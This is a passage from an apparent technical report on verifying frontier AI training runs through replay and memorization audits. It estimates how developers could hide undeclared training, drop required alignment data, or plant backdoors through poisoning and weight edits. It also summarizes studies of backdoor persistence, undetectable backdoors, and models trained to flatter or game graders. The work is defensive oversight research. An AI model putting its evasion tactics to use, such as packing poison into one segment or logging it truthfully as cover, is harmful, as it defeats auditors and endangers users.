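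Smaller amounts also have measurable effects. In *PRISM* (2026), Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues gave seven open models with 3 to 24 billion weights a mid-training phase of about 27 billion tokens. Math scores rose by 15 to 40 points and code scores by 5 to 12. In the example run, that many tokens fill 17 segments, and catching the substitution takes about 1,600 random replays. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that 10 billion tokens, or seven segments, were enough to choose between four candidate mixes for Steerling-8B.

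Ettinger and colleagues used even fewer tokens in tests of single data sources. One test compared two phases of 5 billion tokens, one with only web text and one that included reasoning exercises. The exercises raised the score on grade-school math from 18.4 to 26.8 and on a programming test from 7.9 to 19.5. Such a phase would touch four segments of the example run, and the inspector would need about 5,270 replays. In another test, a phase with 1.1 billion tokens of new math problems and as much web text raised the model's score on a math benchmark by 13 points. That phase would touch only two segments, but the team had modeled the problems on the benchmark's training examples, so the gain is little evidence of better general mathematical ability.

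These scores describe models before post-training, which consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If post-training closed the gap, a developer would have little reason to change the earlier mix. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared versions of one model after identical fine-tuning. Mid-training on 500 billion tokens of software data raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults, by 3.8 percentage points, and most of the gain had appeared by 100 billion tokens. That gain is far smaller than those in the table.

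For difficult reasoning, the gap seems to widen instead. Runwal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked poorly on most of the original models, but brought the mid-trained ones from an average of under 12 at the start to between 29 and 42 on six reasoning tests. Including science data in mid-training added 17 to 28 points on a graduate-level science test after reinforcement learning, while changing the reinforcement learning data changed the score by less than two points. A developer who wants a strong reasoning model therefore has a motive to falsify the late phase, and the minimum they must fabricate is probably a few dozen segments or fewer.

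### Where to use the replays

All these phases come at the end of training, which suggests that the inspector should look there first. Runwal and colleagues tried the same mid-training at three points in the development of a three-billion-weight model. The model scored 9.4 and 10.0 on a mathematics competition when mid-trained at the two earlier points, and 23.6 when mid-trained at the last. They caution that they tested only one model, which may simply have been stronger by the last point. The experiment also doesn't measure how well the effects of early data would survive the rest of a run.

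Some evidence suggests a limit on how tightly a developer can pack undeclared data. In controlled experiments with code, *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that a high share of specialized data worked when it was introduced early, but the share had to be lower when it was introduced late. Raising the share late in training didn't make up for a late start. Mixing specialized with general text also worked better than using specialized text alone. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two Japanese models for which half of the mid-training sampling weight stayed on the ordinary pretraining mix. A developer who copied that proportion would have to fake twice as many segments as one who filled each faked segment with undeclared data.

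On balance, the late segments seem to deserve more replays. Ettinger and colleagues concentrated on removing test questions from their late data because earlier studies had found that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. Late data are therefore the most likely to last into the finished model, and the memorization test is weakest there, at least in small models.

Concentrating replays on the late phase greatly reduces the number needed. Suppose the inspector treats the last 200 segments of the example run as the late phase. If a developer must fake 63 of them to get a gain like that of Olmo 3, eight random replays among the 200 have a 95% chance of catching the faking. Replays spread over the whole run would need to number 463 for the same chance. If only four of the 200 are faked, the inspector needs 105 replays instead of about 5,270. The inspector could even replay all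 200, which is 2% of the run and takes less than six days on 1,000 chips. Sufficiently precise replays would then catch anything false in the late phase.

The developer would respond by moving the false data earlier, so the inspector must also replay some segments from the rest of the run. How many depends on how much less an early segment contributes, which nobody has measured for large models. If it contributed a fifth as much, the developer would have to fake 315 early segments to match 63 late ones, and 92 replays among the first 9,800 segments would have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. With the eight late replays, the total is 100, or 1% of the run. A developer who split the gain evenly between the two parts would still have about a 94% chance of being caught. If early segments contribute as much as late ones, the inspector would again need about 460 replays.

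The inspector also has to decide where the late phase begins, and developers' practices vary widely. *Think Twice* (2026) reports that the last of Metis-1.6's three data phases used 40 billion of 805 billion tokens, or 5%. Each LLM-jp-4 model had 1.26 trillion tokens of mid-training, which would fill 788 segments of the example run. Finding 63 faked segments among 788 takes 36 replays, so setting the boundary early adds little work. The inspector should base the boundary on the learning rate and the actual changes in the data, because a developer could call the last tenth of a run ordinary pretraining.

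### Leaving out required safety data

A developer may also want to omit data that the rules require. Some developers train models on documents that describe how an AI system should behave, to try to shape its behavior in situations that later training doesn't cover. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested this with up to a billion tokens of such documents. In one experiment, a model with 110 billion weights had to assign trading ships, either by the rules of an invented charter or for the highest profit. After training on 190 million tokens about the charter and fine-tuning on examples that fitted both motives, the model followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted.

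In the example run, the 190 million tokens of required text are about an eighth of one segment, so a developer could skip them all by faking a single segment. Catching that would take 9,500 random replays. But the log must include the location of the required texts, so if they form a block, the inspector can replay that one segment.

If the texts are scattered in an order derived from the seed, the developer can't choose where they fall. At 8,000 tokens each, there are 23,750 texts, and about 91% of segments contain at least one, so two random replays have a 99% chance of including an affected segment. But the replay would have to detect one or a few missing texts among 200,000, and ordinary tolerances may be too loose for that.

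The memorization test suits this case better, because the inspector knows which texts to score and can pool the results from all the segments. Under Choi and colleagues' assumptions about compute, the inspector can score every required text before and after its segment, along with an equal number of held-out texts, using less than a fifth of the compute of one replay. This doesn't count the time to read the checkpoints.

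Proof that a model trained on the documents doesn't establish that they still affect its behavior. When Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples to favor profit, the model followed the charter in only 13% of cases where the charter and profit conflicted. In ordinary conversation, it still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Even without opposing examples, the documents had only a partial effect. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, but models learned the five demonstrated rules equally well without the documents. A developer that wants to escape the requirement therefore has little reason to falsify the pretraining log. It can train on every required text, log it truthfully, and reverse the effect with a small amount of undeclared fine-tuning,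 so the inspector also needs the fine-tuning log.

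## Inserting a backdoor

A backdoor takes far less data than a broad change in what a model knows, because the developer only wants the model to give one response to one trigger and otherwise behave as before. The late training phases that raised math scores used billions of tokens, while researchers have installed simple backdoors with less than half a million tokens. That amount fits easily into one segment, so replaying randomly chosen segments is a weak defense, and in the hardest case for the inspector, the developer doesn't have to fake anything.

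### A near-constant number of documents

Studies of data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data, used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be 16 billion tokens in the example run. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. They trained models with 600 million, two billion, seven billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount, so the data sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each data set and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

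The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, and counted a rise of 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in every run, however much clean text lay between them.

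They got similar results for two other behaviors. They trained a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model to switch from English to German by resuming its pretraining from the halfway point, and they fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three sizes of data set.

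The example run lies well outside the range of these experiments. It has about eight times as many weights as the largest model, 60 times as much data, and 160 tokens per weight, where Souly and colleagues used at most 40. They expect larger models to be no harder to poison, because larger models learn from fewer examples. Their data don't contradict this, but the claim that 250 documents would be enough here is an extrapolation.

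### Harder behaviors need more

All three behaviors are simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that a result about gibberish output doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for leaking data.

Later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed depends strongly on the behavior. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-weight model, in which the backdoor was a hidden call to a software tool. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750, even when they made up almost half of the data, and it became common only at about 1,000 or more.

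Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) planted a backdoor closer to what a malicious developer might want, one that made an agent run an attacker's command on a user's computer. They built the agents from models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion pretraining tokens, about 500,000 short documents, and kept all later training clean. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the success rate was 92.7% for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest.

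With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5% success. In a single run with this harder trigger, reducing the poison from 500,000 documents to 2,500 cut success from 20.0% to 1.4%. Those 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, yet they had almost no effect. The attack's improvement with model size is worrying, but Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same amount of data. They showed that larger models are more susceptible to a given amount of poison, but did not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training data grow.

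Other results are less consistent. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies small sets of weights added to a finished model, reports that a seven-billion-weight model needed at most 15 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, while a 1.5-billion-weight model needed at least 23. But in *ToxScreen* (2026), which covers models from one to 70 billion weights, a backdoor that slanted the model's sentiment worked at four sizes and failed completely at seven and 70 billion. Another backdoor, which caused wrong classifications, worked on most models but only 2 to 15% of the time on an eight-billion-weight Llama.

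An inspector therefore can't treat 250 as a general constant. The exact number matters less to a dishonest developer than to an outsider, who has to smuggle every document past the developer. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a malicious model builder can poison any share of the data, up to all of it. One segment of the example run has room for about 950,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

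### How long a backdoor lasts

Later training on clean data weakens a backdoor, but how much varies widely. Souly and colleagues gave their language-switching Pythia models at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, and the backdoor's success rate fell slowly. The speed of the decline depended on how they had arranged the poison, but they tried too few arrangements to find a pattern. Clean data had a larger effect in fine-tuning, where 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero when all the poison had come at the start.

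They also removed the backdoor almost completely from Pythia by training it on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English. These examples directly countered the hidden behavior, so only someone who already suspects what that behavior is could use this remedy. Hu and colleagues instead used ordinary clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. With the natural trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

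*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in an agent with seven billion weights. Reinforcement learning then left the rate almost unchanged in one setting and raised it from 51% to 70% in another. An inspector therefore can't rely on routine later training to remove a backdoor.

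### Packing the poison into one segment

If the developer spreads 250 undeclared poisoned documents across 250 segments, one in each, the inspector needs 118 random replays for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of those segments. Detecting the document also requires a replay precise enough to notice a change in a millionth of the segment's data. If the developer puts all 250 documents in one segment, the inspector needs 9,500 replays for the same chance of drawing it.

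The experiments on distribution suggest that packing the poison into a few steps works but takes more poisoned texts. Souly and colleagues poisoned every step, every second step or every fifth, and made 10%, 25% or 50% of the texts in those steps poisonous. The spacing hardly mattered, but at higher densities the model had to be trained on more poisoned texts before the backdoor worked. They tentatively suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates that include poison, so crowding many poisoned texts into one update wastes some of them. In the most extreme test, they trained on only poisoned texts for a few steps. Four such steps, with about 4,100 texts in total, were enough for a high success rate, whether they came a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or almost at the end.

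A segment of the example run has 100 steps, so spreading 250 poisoned documents over it puts two or three in each step, which is far less dense than in any of those tests. If the effect depends on the number of separate updates, 100 may be too few for 250 documents to have their full effect, and the developer might fake three segments, which would take about 6,320 replays to catch. The larger batches are a more serious obstacle. A step of the example run contains nearly eight times as many tokens as a Pythia step, so a single poisoned document contributes less to each update. The developer can compensate by adding more poisoned documents, and the segment has plenty of room for them. One faked segment therefore looks like enough for a simple backdoor, although nobody has shown this for a run of this size.

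The next table compares the simplest backdoor with the one that Hu and colleagues installed. The last two columns apply if the inspector also runs the memorization test and replays every segment in which more than 5% of the logged data seems missing.

| Backdoor | Poisoned tokens | Faked segments if packed | Replays for 95% detection | Faked segments with the 5% limit | Replays for 95% detection |
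|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 | 1 | 9,500 | 1 | 9,500 |
| Attacker's command, same number of tokens as in the experiment | 100 million | 1 | 9,500 | 2 | about 7,760 |
| Attacker's command, same share of the data as in the experiment | 16 billion | 10 | about 2,590 | 200 | 148 |

The memorization test substantially increases how much a cheater must fake only if complex backdoors need a fixed share of the data. If they need a fixed number of tokens, even the harder backdoor fits into a sixteenth of a segment, and the test raises the minimum from one faked segment to two.

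The developer must also decide when in the run to insert the poison. Poison inserted early has to survive all the clean training that follows, while poison inserted late is trained on at a low learning rate. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models with a falling learning rate, they found that poison at the very end was ineffective. But when they trained Pythia on fully poisoned steps at the final, lowest learning rate of its schedule, four steps were still enough, so a developer who controls whole steps can wait until the end.

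This is another good reason for the inspector to replay all of the last 200 segments. A packed backdoor would then have to survive 20,000 clean steps, about 12 times the 1,700 that Souly and colleagues tested. It might survive, particularly if the developer used a lot of poisoned data, but the developer could no longer count on that and would have to check whether the backdoor still worked in the finished model.

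### Poison in a truthful log

None of these replays would catch a developer who logs the poisoned documents truthfully, because the log would pass even if the inspector replayed the whole run. The rule that derives the order of the data from a seed doesn't help either, because it scatters the documents at random, as Souly and colleagues did in their main experiments.

Logging the poison truthfully also gives the developer an excuse. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders can plant text through the public discussion features of websites, and estimated how much of it would survive crawling and filtering and end up in a training set. A developer whose data are found to contain poison can therefore say that it came from the web, and may be right. A failed replay is much harder to explain. For a covert adversary,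 truthful logging thus seems safer than faking even one segment, unless someone examines the data closely.

In the example run, such an examination would have to look for 250 poisoned texts among two billion. A random sample needs about 24 million texts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. An audit that replays 118 segments already opens about that many, but somebody still has to recognize the poisoned text among them.

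False alarms are a bigger problem than computing power. Running a classifier with a billion weights over the entire data set takes 3.2 × 10^22 operations, at two per weight per token, or about as many as 33 replays. If the classifier wrongly flags one text in 10,000, someone has to look at 200,000 harmless texts.

Hu and colleagues argue that a filter must catch nearly every poisoned document, because so few are enough to insert a backdoor. An auditor has an easier job, since finding one unmistakable example may be enough to start an investigation. A classifier with only a 1.2% chance of recognizing each of 250 poisoned documents would have a 95% chance of catching at least one if those chances were independent. They are not, because the documents serve one purpose and probably resemble one another, so a classifier that misses one may miss them all. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of poisoned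 document, and the more effective kind read like ordinary technical prose, which gave a filter little to search for.

An auditor could instead look for an odd phrase or response that recurs in many otherwise unrelated documents. This should work against the attacks described so far, which all depend on repetition. But Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model responses that never appear in its training text, and a search for repeated responses would miss it. The auditor could also compare the logged web texts with an independent archive of the web and concentrate on those missing from it. Graf and colleagues' results suggest that a patient developer could get around this too by posting the poison online first.

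Tests of the finished model are less likely to reveal a backdoor. The four-billion-weight models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. On prompts without the trigger, the agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. The adapters in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also stayed about 95 to 97% accurate on clean inputs, regardless of how many poisoned examples they were trained on. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger is very unlikely to type it by chance.

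Some backdoors can be detected without the trigger. In *SilentCall*'s experiments, models trained on more poisoned than clean examples were easy to catch because they misbehaved even when the trigger was absent. *ToxScreen* reports that models of 8 and 12 billion weights with a backdoor meant to suppress refusals complied with 23 to 45% of harmful requests without the trigger. Such tests will catch a careless developer, but a developer who runs them before release can adjust the mix of poisoned and clean examples.

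Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by requiring a person to confirm risky commands. This works regardless of what the trigger is or how the backdoor was inserted. It protects users, but an inspector can't use it to tell whether the developer's declaration was honest.

Replay and data audits therefore depend on each other. A replay audit of 294 segments has a 2.9% chance of drawing the one segment a developer has faked to hide the poison. If a data audit is more likely than that to expose logged poison, faking the segment is again safer for the developer than logging the poison. An inspector who worries about backdoors gains little from improving one audit while the other is weak.

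### Small edits to the weights

A developer can also insert a backdoor without poisoned data, by changing the weights directly at one checkpoint and then continuing to train as declared. Like other alterations at a single point, this requires faking only one segment. Choi and colleagues list small edits of this kind, along with small additions of data, among the attacks their method doesn't catch.

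The memorization test finds nothing here, as with added data, and the distance test barely registers a small edit. If honest training moves them by a distance m and the edit moves them by 0.1m in an unrelated direction, the total is

√(m² + (0.1m)²) ≈ 1.005m.

Half a percent is too little to stand out from the normal variation between segments. A replay is much more sensitive because it compares the resulting weights. The same edit would produce a relative error of about 10%, which is easy to see unless the tolerance is very loose. But the inspector can again catch it only by selecting that one segment for replay.

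The last checkpoint is the most attractive place for a cheater to make an edit, since no later training can disturb it. Always replaying the final segment removes this option and takes only one replay. If the last 200 segments are always replayed, the cheater has to make the edit before them, and it must then survive a long stretch of ordinary training. Whether a small edit would survive that long is an open question, and Choi and colleagues don't measure how small an effective edit can be.

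### Backdoors that no test can find

Better tests of finished models may not solve the problem even in principle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give a precise definition of an undetectable backdoor for classifiers with two possible outputs, +1 and −1. Honest training produces a classifier h. The dishonest trainer produces another, h̃, together with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can turn an input x into a very similar input x′ for which

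h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

In their example, a bank outsources the training of a program that approves loans. A trainer who inserts a backdoor can then get any customer approved by changing a few digits of the application. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model h̃ from the honestly trained model h without the key.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results, which differ in what the inspector can see. In the first, the inspector can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A trainer can then add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier by using digital signatures, which nobody can forge without the key. The inspector, who lacks the key, cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. The trainer can also make this kind of backdoor persist when the client trains the model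 further.

In the second result, the inspector also has the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof covers random Fourier features, a method in which training adjusts only a simple classifier on top of randomly chosen features. A similar proof covers networks with one hidden layer. Both proofs assume, as cryptographers already believe, that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution.

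The second result is more troubling for a replay audit because the data and the algorithm are genuine, so the log contains no faked segments and every replay succeeds. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that verified training can help only if the trainer doesn't control the randomness. The client could supply it, the trainer could prove that it drew the random numbers correctly, or several parties could generate them together.

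The seed rule of Choi and colleagues comes close to this. A developer can still choose the 32-bit number in the seed, which allows about 4.3 billion sets of starting weights. But a public generator produces each set, and picking the best of them is much weaker than designing one to contain a hidden structure. So the rule seems to block this route in pretraining, as long as the inspector checks the starting weights.

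Neither result applies directly to a large language model under a replay audit. The second covers only simple models, and training a language model changes all of its weights, which might destroy a structure hidden in the starting values. The first covers any classifier, but an inspector with a sealed log can do more than submit inputs. Ordinary training wouldn't produce the signature mechanism, so the developer would have to build it into the declared program, where a reader might notice it, or insert it at a checkpoint, which would mean faking a segment. The theory does rule out any general guarantee that testing a finished model will reveal its backdoors, which makes the record of how the model was trained more valuable.

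### Training in parallel

A client who can't test for backdoors may still notice that one trainer's results differ from everyone else's. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a client who sends data and instructions to a cloud company, the primary server. The primary server carries out the whole run in short stretches. The client picks some stretches at random and has other companies repeat them from the same starting weights. Honest servers should return models that behave almost alike, but a server that inserts a backdoor has to teach its model something extra.

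In each main experiment, eight of 16 simulated servers were malicious, each with a different backdoor. Over 15 experiments, the method classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly. Its only error was flagging an honest server as malicious early in training. An existing test that tries to reconstruct the trigger from a finished model missed half of the backdoored models when the attacker weakened the backdoor's signal.

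A server that changed the weights very little could pass for an honest one when the client compared the models' weights, but not when the client compared their behavior using Zest, a measure based on how each classifier responds to many partly masked inputs. This is encouraging for detecting small edits, although *OVIG* reports that an adaptive attack got past the method in at least one setting.

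Replication doesn't change the arithmetic of sampling. If one poisoned step is enough, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues put the chance of catching it at

m × k / T,

where m is the number of repeated stretches, k the number of steps in each (not the number of faked segments, as elsewhere) and T the number of steps in the run. This equals the chance that random replay draws a single faked segment. The work is greater, because several servers repeat every chosen stretch. The usual version of the method needs about six honest servers to be more than 95% accurate. If six servers each repeated 294 segments of the example run, they would do 18% as much computing as the original training, for a 2.9% chance of covering the faked segment.

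The client doesn't need its own large cluster. It also doesn't need a fixed tolerance, because the honest servers' results show how much variation is normal. But it must assume that the malicious servers don't cooperate. If they return the same backdoored model and are at least as numerous as the honest ones, the method can flag the honest servers as malicious. The experiments used small image classifiers and one small language model that sorted news articles. Zest works only for classifiers, and Jia, Wyllie and colleagues knew of no equivalent measure for models that generate text. For a confidential frontier model, the developer would also have to let several outside organizations handle its weights and data.

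Even a perfect version of this method would not detect poisoned data that were logged truthfully. In the paper's setting, the client supplies the data and has no reason to poison them, but in an audit of a declared run, the data come from the developer under suspicion. If those data are already poisoned, the honest servers will all train the same backdoor into their models, and the models will match.

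## Adding a capability with a short stretch of undeclared training

A developer may use undeclared training to make the model better at something for every user, such as mathematics or finding bugs in software, rather than to plant a backdoor that links one response to one trigger. The amount of training this takes depends on what the model learned in pretraining. If the model nearly has the ability, a few hundred small updates can bring it out. Building an ability the model lacks can take as much computing as hundreds or thousands of segments, and a replay audit has much chance of detecting the training only in that case.

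### A thousand examples

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a finished open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions, largely from mathematics and science, each with a worked chain of reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The set had 4.7 million tokens, and five passes through it took 315 updates and 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition before this training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when it was forced to reason for longer. Its score on PhD-level science questions rose from 49.0% to 56.6%.

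Five passes come to about 24 million tokens, about as many as one and a half steps of the example run. Fine-tuning the 100-billion-weight example model in the same way would take 1.4 × 10^19 operations, or 1.5% of the operations in a segment. As with a simple backdoor, faking one segment is enough. The 315 updates fit in a segment of 100 steps because each update uses far fewer tokens than a declared step, and undeclared training between two checkpoints doesn't have to follow the declared batch size.

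More data of the same kind added little. When Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned on their full pool of 59,000 questions, training took 394 chip-hours instead of seven, and the model solved 16 problems instead of 15. They suggest that the model had already learned to reason during pretraining and that fine-tuning only activated the ability.

Other results in the paper complicate this. The original model still did worse than the fine-tuned model when it was given 64 attempts at each question and its most common answer was used. A model that another team had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% in the competition, compared with 50.0% for the model fine-tuned on 1,000. The choice of examples also mattered a lot. With 1,000 questions drawn at random from the higher-quality part of the pool, the model solved only 11 problems, and with 1,000 chosen only for variety it solved 8, no more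 than before fine-tuning. So part of the ability may have come from Gemini, through well-chosen examples. This makes little difference to the inspector, because a developer that already has a stronger model can easily produce such examples.

*m1* (2025) applied the same recipe to medical reasoning and needed only a few hours on 16 H100s for a 32-billion-weight model. But *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports that the gain varies greatly between starting models, and that models with three billion weights or fewer don't consistently benefit. The conversion into segments is therefore a more reliable estimate of the computing needed than of the capability gained. The example model is above that size, but Muennighoff and colleagues started from a model that had already been fine-tuned. Nobody knows whether 1,000 examples would help as much in the middle of pretraining, or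 whether the effect would last through the rest of training.

### Narrow data with broad effects

Small amounts of fine-tuning can also change behavior that the training data does not cover. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment on this effect, in which Betley and others fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models then began to behave in toxic and harmful ways in ordinary conversation, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear with secure code, or with flawed code that the data presented as educational.

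Later experiments found it in larger models and with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained 32-billion-weight models on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice, which would fill less than half a step of the example run even at a generous 1,000 tokens each. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used only about 20 examples, repeated ten times, to train models of 7 to 20 billion weights to flatter users, and about 1,000 examples to train them to exploit flaws in how graders score their work.

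Few developers would want a model with emergent misalignment, but the experiments matter to an inspector because they show how poorly the subject of a text predicts its effect on a model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that some data sets cause emergent misalignment even though each sample looks innocent, and that researchers still disagree about why. Some think that fine-tuning strengthens a bad character already latent in the model, while others point to the intent that the data imply or to the training process itself. Until they settle this, an inspector can't set a threshold below which undeclared data would be harmless.

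### How much reinforcement learning takes

Reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities as well as bring out ones it nearly has. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that scaling it up lets a model do tasks it could not do before, however much computing it used to answer. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3, with o3 scoring 22 points higher on the capability index at about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored only ten points above GPT-4o, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Anthropic's data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that GPT-4.5 scaled pretraining up by another factor of ten. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have brought the larger gain.

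Developers have rapidly increased the computing they use for post-training. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 chip-hours for all post-training, out of 2.788 million in total, though the model gained part of its reasoning ability by copying another model that had learned it through reinforcement learning. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues report that post-training for Olmo 3 took about nine days and that pretraining still used most of the chip-hours.

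Digital Applied (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used more computing to post-train its model Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the model it started from. It also cites an outside estimate that Cursor's own training made up about 85% of the total computing for Composer 2.5. Cursor adapts other companies' models to a single purpose, so its share may be unusually high. But Lambert (2026) warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming too resource-intensive for most researchers.

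In controlled experiments with a 20-million-weight model, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With little pretraining, extra reinforcement learning could not make up for the weak starting model. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) predicts that the best share first rises and then falls, and that pretraining keeps the largest part. Neither result reliably predicts the best share for a model 5,000 times as large.

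If reinforcement learning takes a share r of all the computing and pretraining takes 10,000 segments' worth, the reinforcement learning amounts to

10,000 × r / (1 − r)

segments' worth. The table assumes that the cluster has no slack.

| Undeclared training | Computing, in segments | Minimum faking | Replays for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reasoning examples, as in *s1* | 0.015 | 1 | 9,500 |
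| 59,000 reasoning examples | about 0.7 | 1 | 9,500 |
| Post-training with the same share as DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 19 | about 1,460 |
| Reinforcement learning, 5% of the total | 526 | 526 | 56 |
| Reinforcement learning, 32% of the total | 4,706 | 4,706 | 5 |
| Post-training on the scale of Composer 1.5 | over 10,000 | more than the log contains | none; the work doesn't fit |

The lower rows show how much developers chose to use or what worked best in a small experiment, not the minimum needed for a worthwhile gain. A cheater content with half the improvement might need far fewer segments. An inspector who wants to keep a cheater from adding a particular ability should therefore treat these figures as upper estimates of the minimum number of segments the cheater must fake.

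The example run is a realistic size. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish of Anthropic as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations each, and many took far less. The example run takes about a tenth of 10^26 operations.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to audit

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers. It generates several answers to each prompt, a program or another model grades them, and the update makes the better ones more likely. The answers don't exist until the model generates them during training, so the developer can't hash them in advance, and Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol. A developer could still hash the prompts and their order in advance. But it would see the current weights before it logged the answers, so it could craft data using those weights,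 which the seed rule prevents in pretraining.

An inspector can still replay the updates if the log contains every answer and grade, but replay doesn't establish which model produced the answers. A developer could train on answers from a stronger model and log them as the declared model's own, and every update would replay correctly. The inspector therefore also has to check how the answers were generated and graded.

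Generated text is hard to reproduce. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their test scores changed with the batch size and with how they divided the model among chips, even with the same random seeds and no random choice of words. Many answers matched for thousands of tokens, then differed in one token and ended up completely different. Allowing for small differences in weights doesn't solve this problem. An inspector could instead feed the logged answer through the model and check, token by token, whether the sealed seed would have led to each choice. This is also faster than regenerating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once instead of producing them one at a time.

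Generation is also slow, which adds to the chip time a run needs. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the computing into generating answers, updating the model and grading. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so generation needs fewer operations than updating unless the developer discards most of the answers. But generation can easily take more chip time. If it runs at 5% of the chips' peak rate and updates run at 30%, generation takes two-thirds of the time spent on the two. An inspector who repeats only the updates would then leave most of the chip time unchecked, and a developer could hide other work by overstating how much it generated.

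The memorization test is also doubtful here, because a model already assigns high probability to its own answers before it trains on them. Choi and colleagues tried the test only on ordinary pretraining.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a different check, in which the developer would supply zero-knowledge proofs that a run followed the declared procedure, without revealing the weights or the data. Their design covers the pretraining of dense models, and they list reinforcement learning among 13 open problems. To extend the design to reinforcement learning, the developer would have to commit to the random seeds used for generation, prove that the stored answers follow from those seeds and the current model, and commit to the reference model that keeps training from drifting too far. If another model grades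 the answers, it needs its own verified training record. They recommend starting with mathematics and code, where a fixed rule can grade the answers. Even for pretraining, they expect a working prototype to take about three years.

### Training after the log ends

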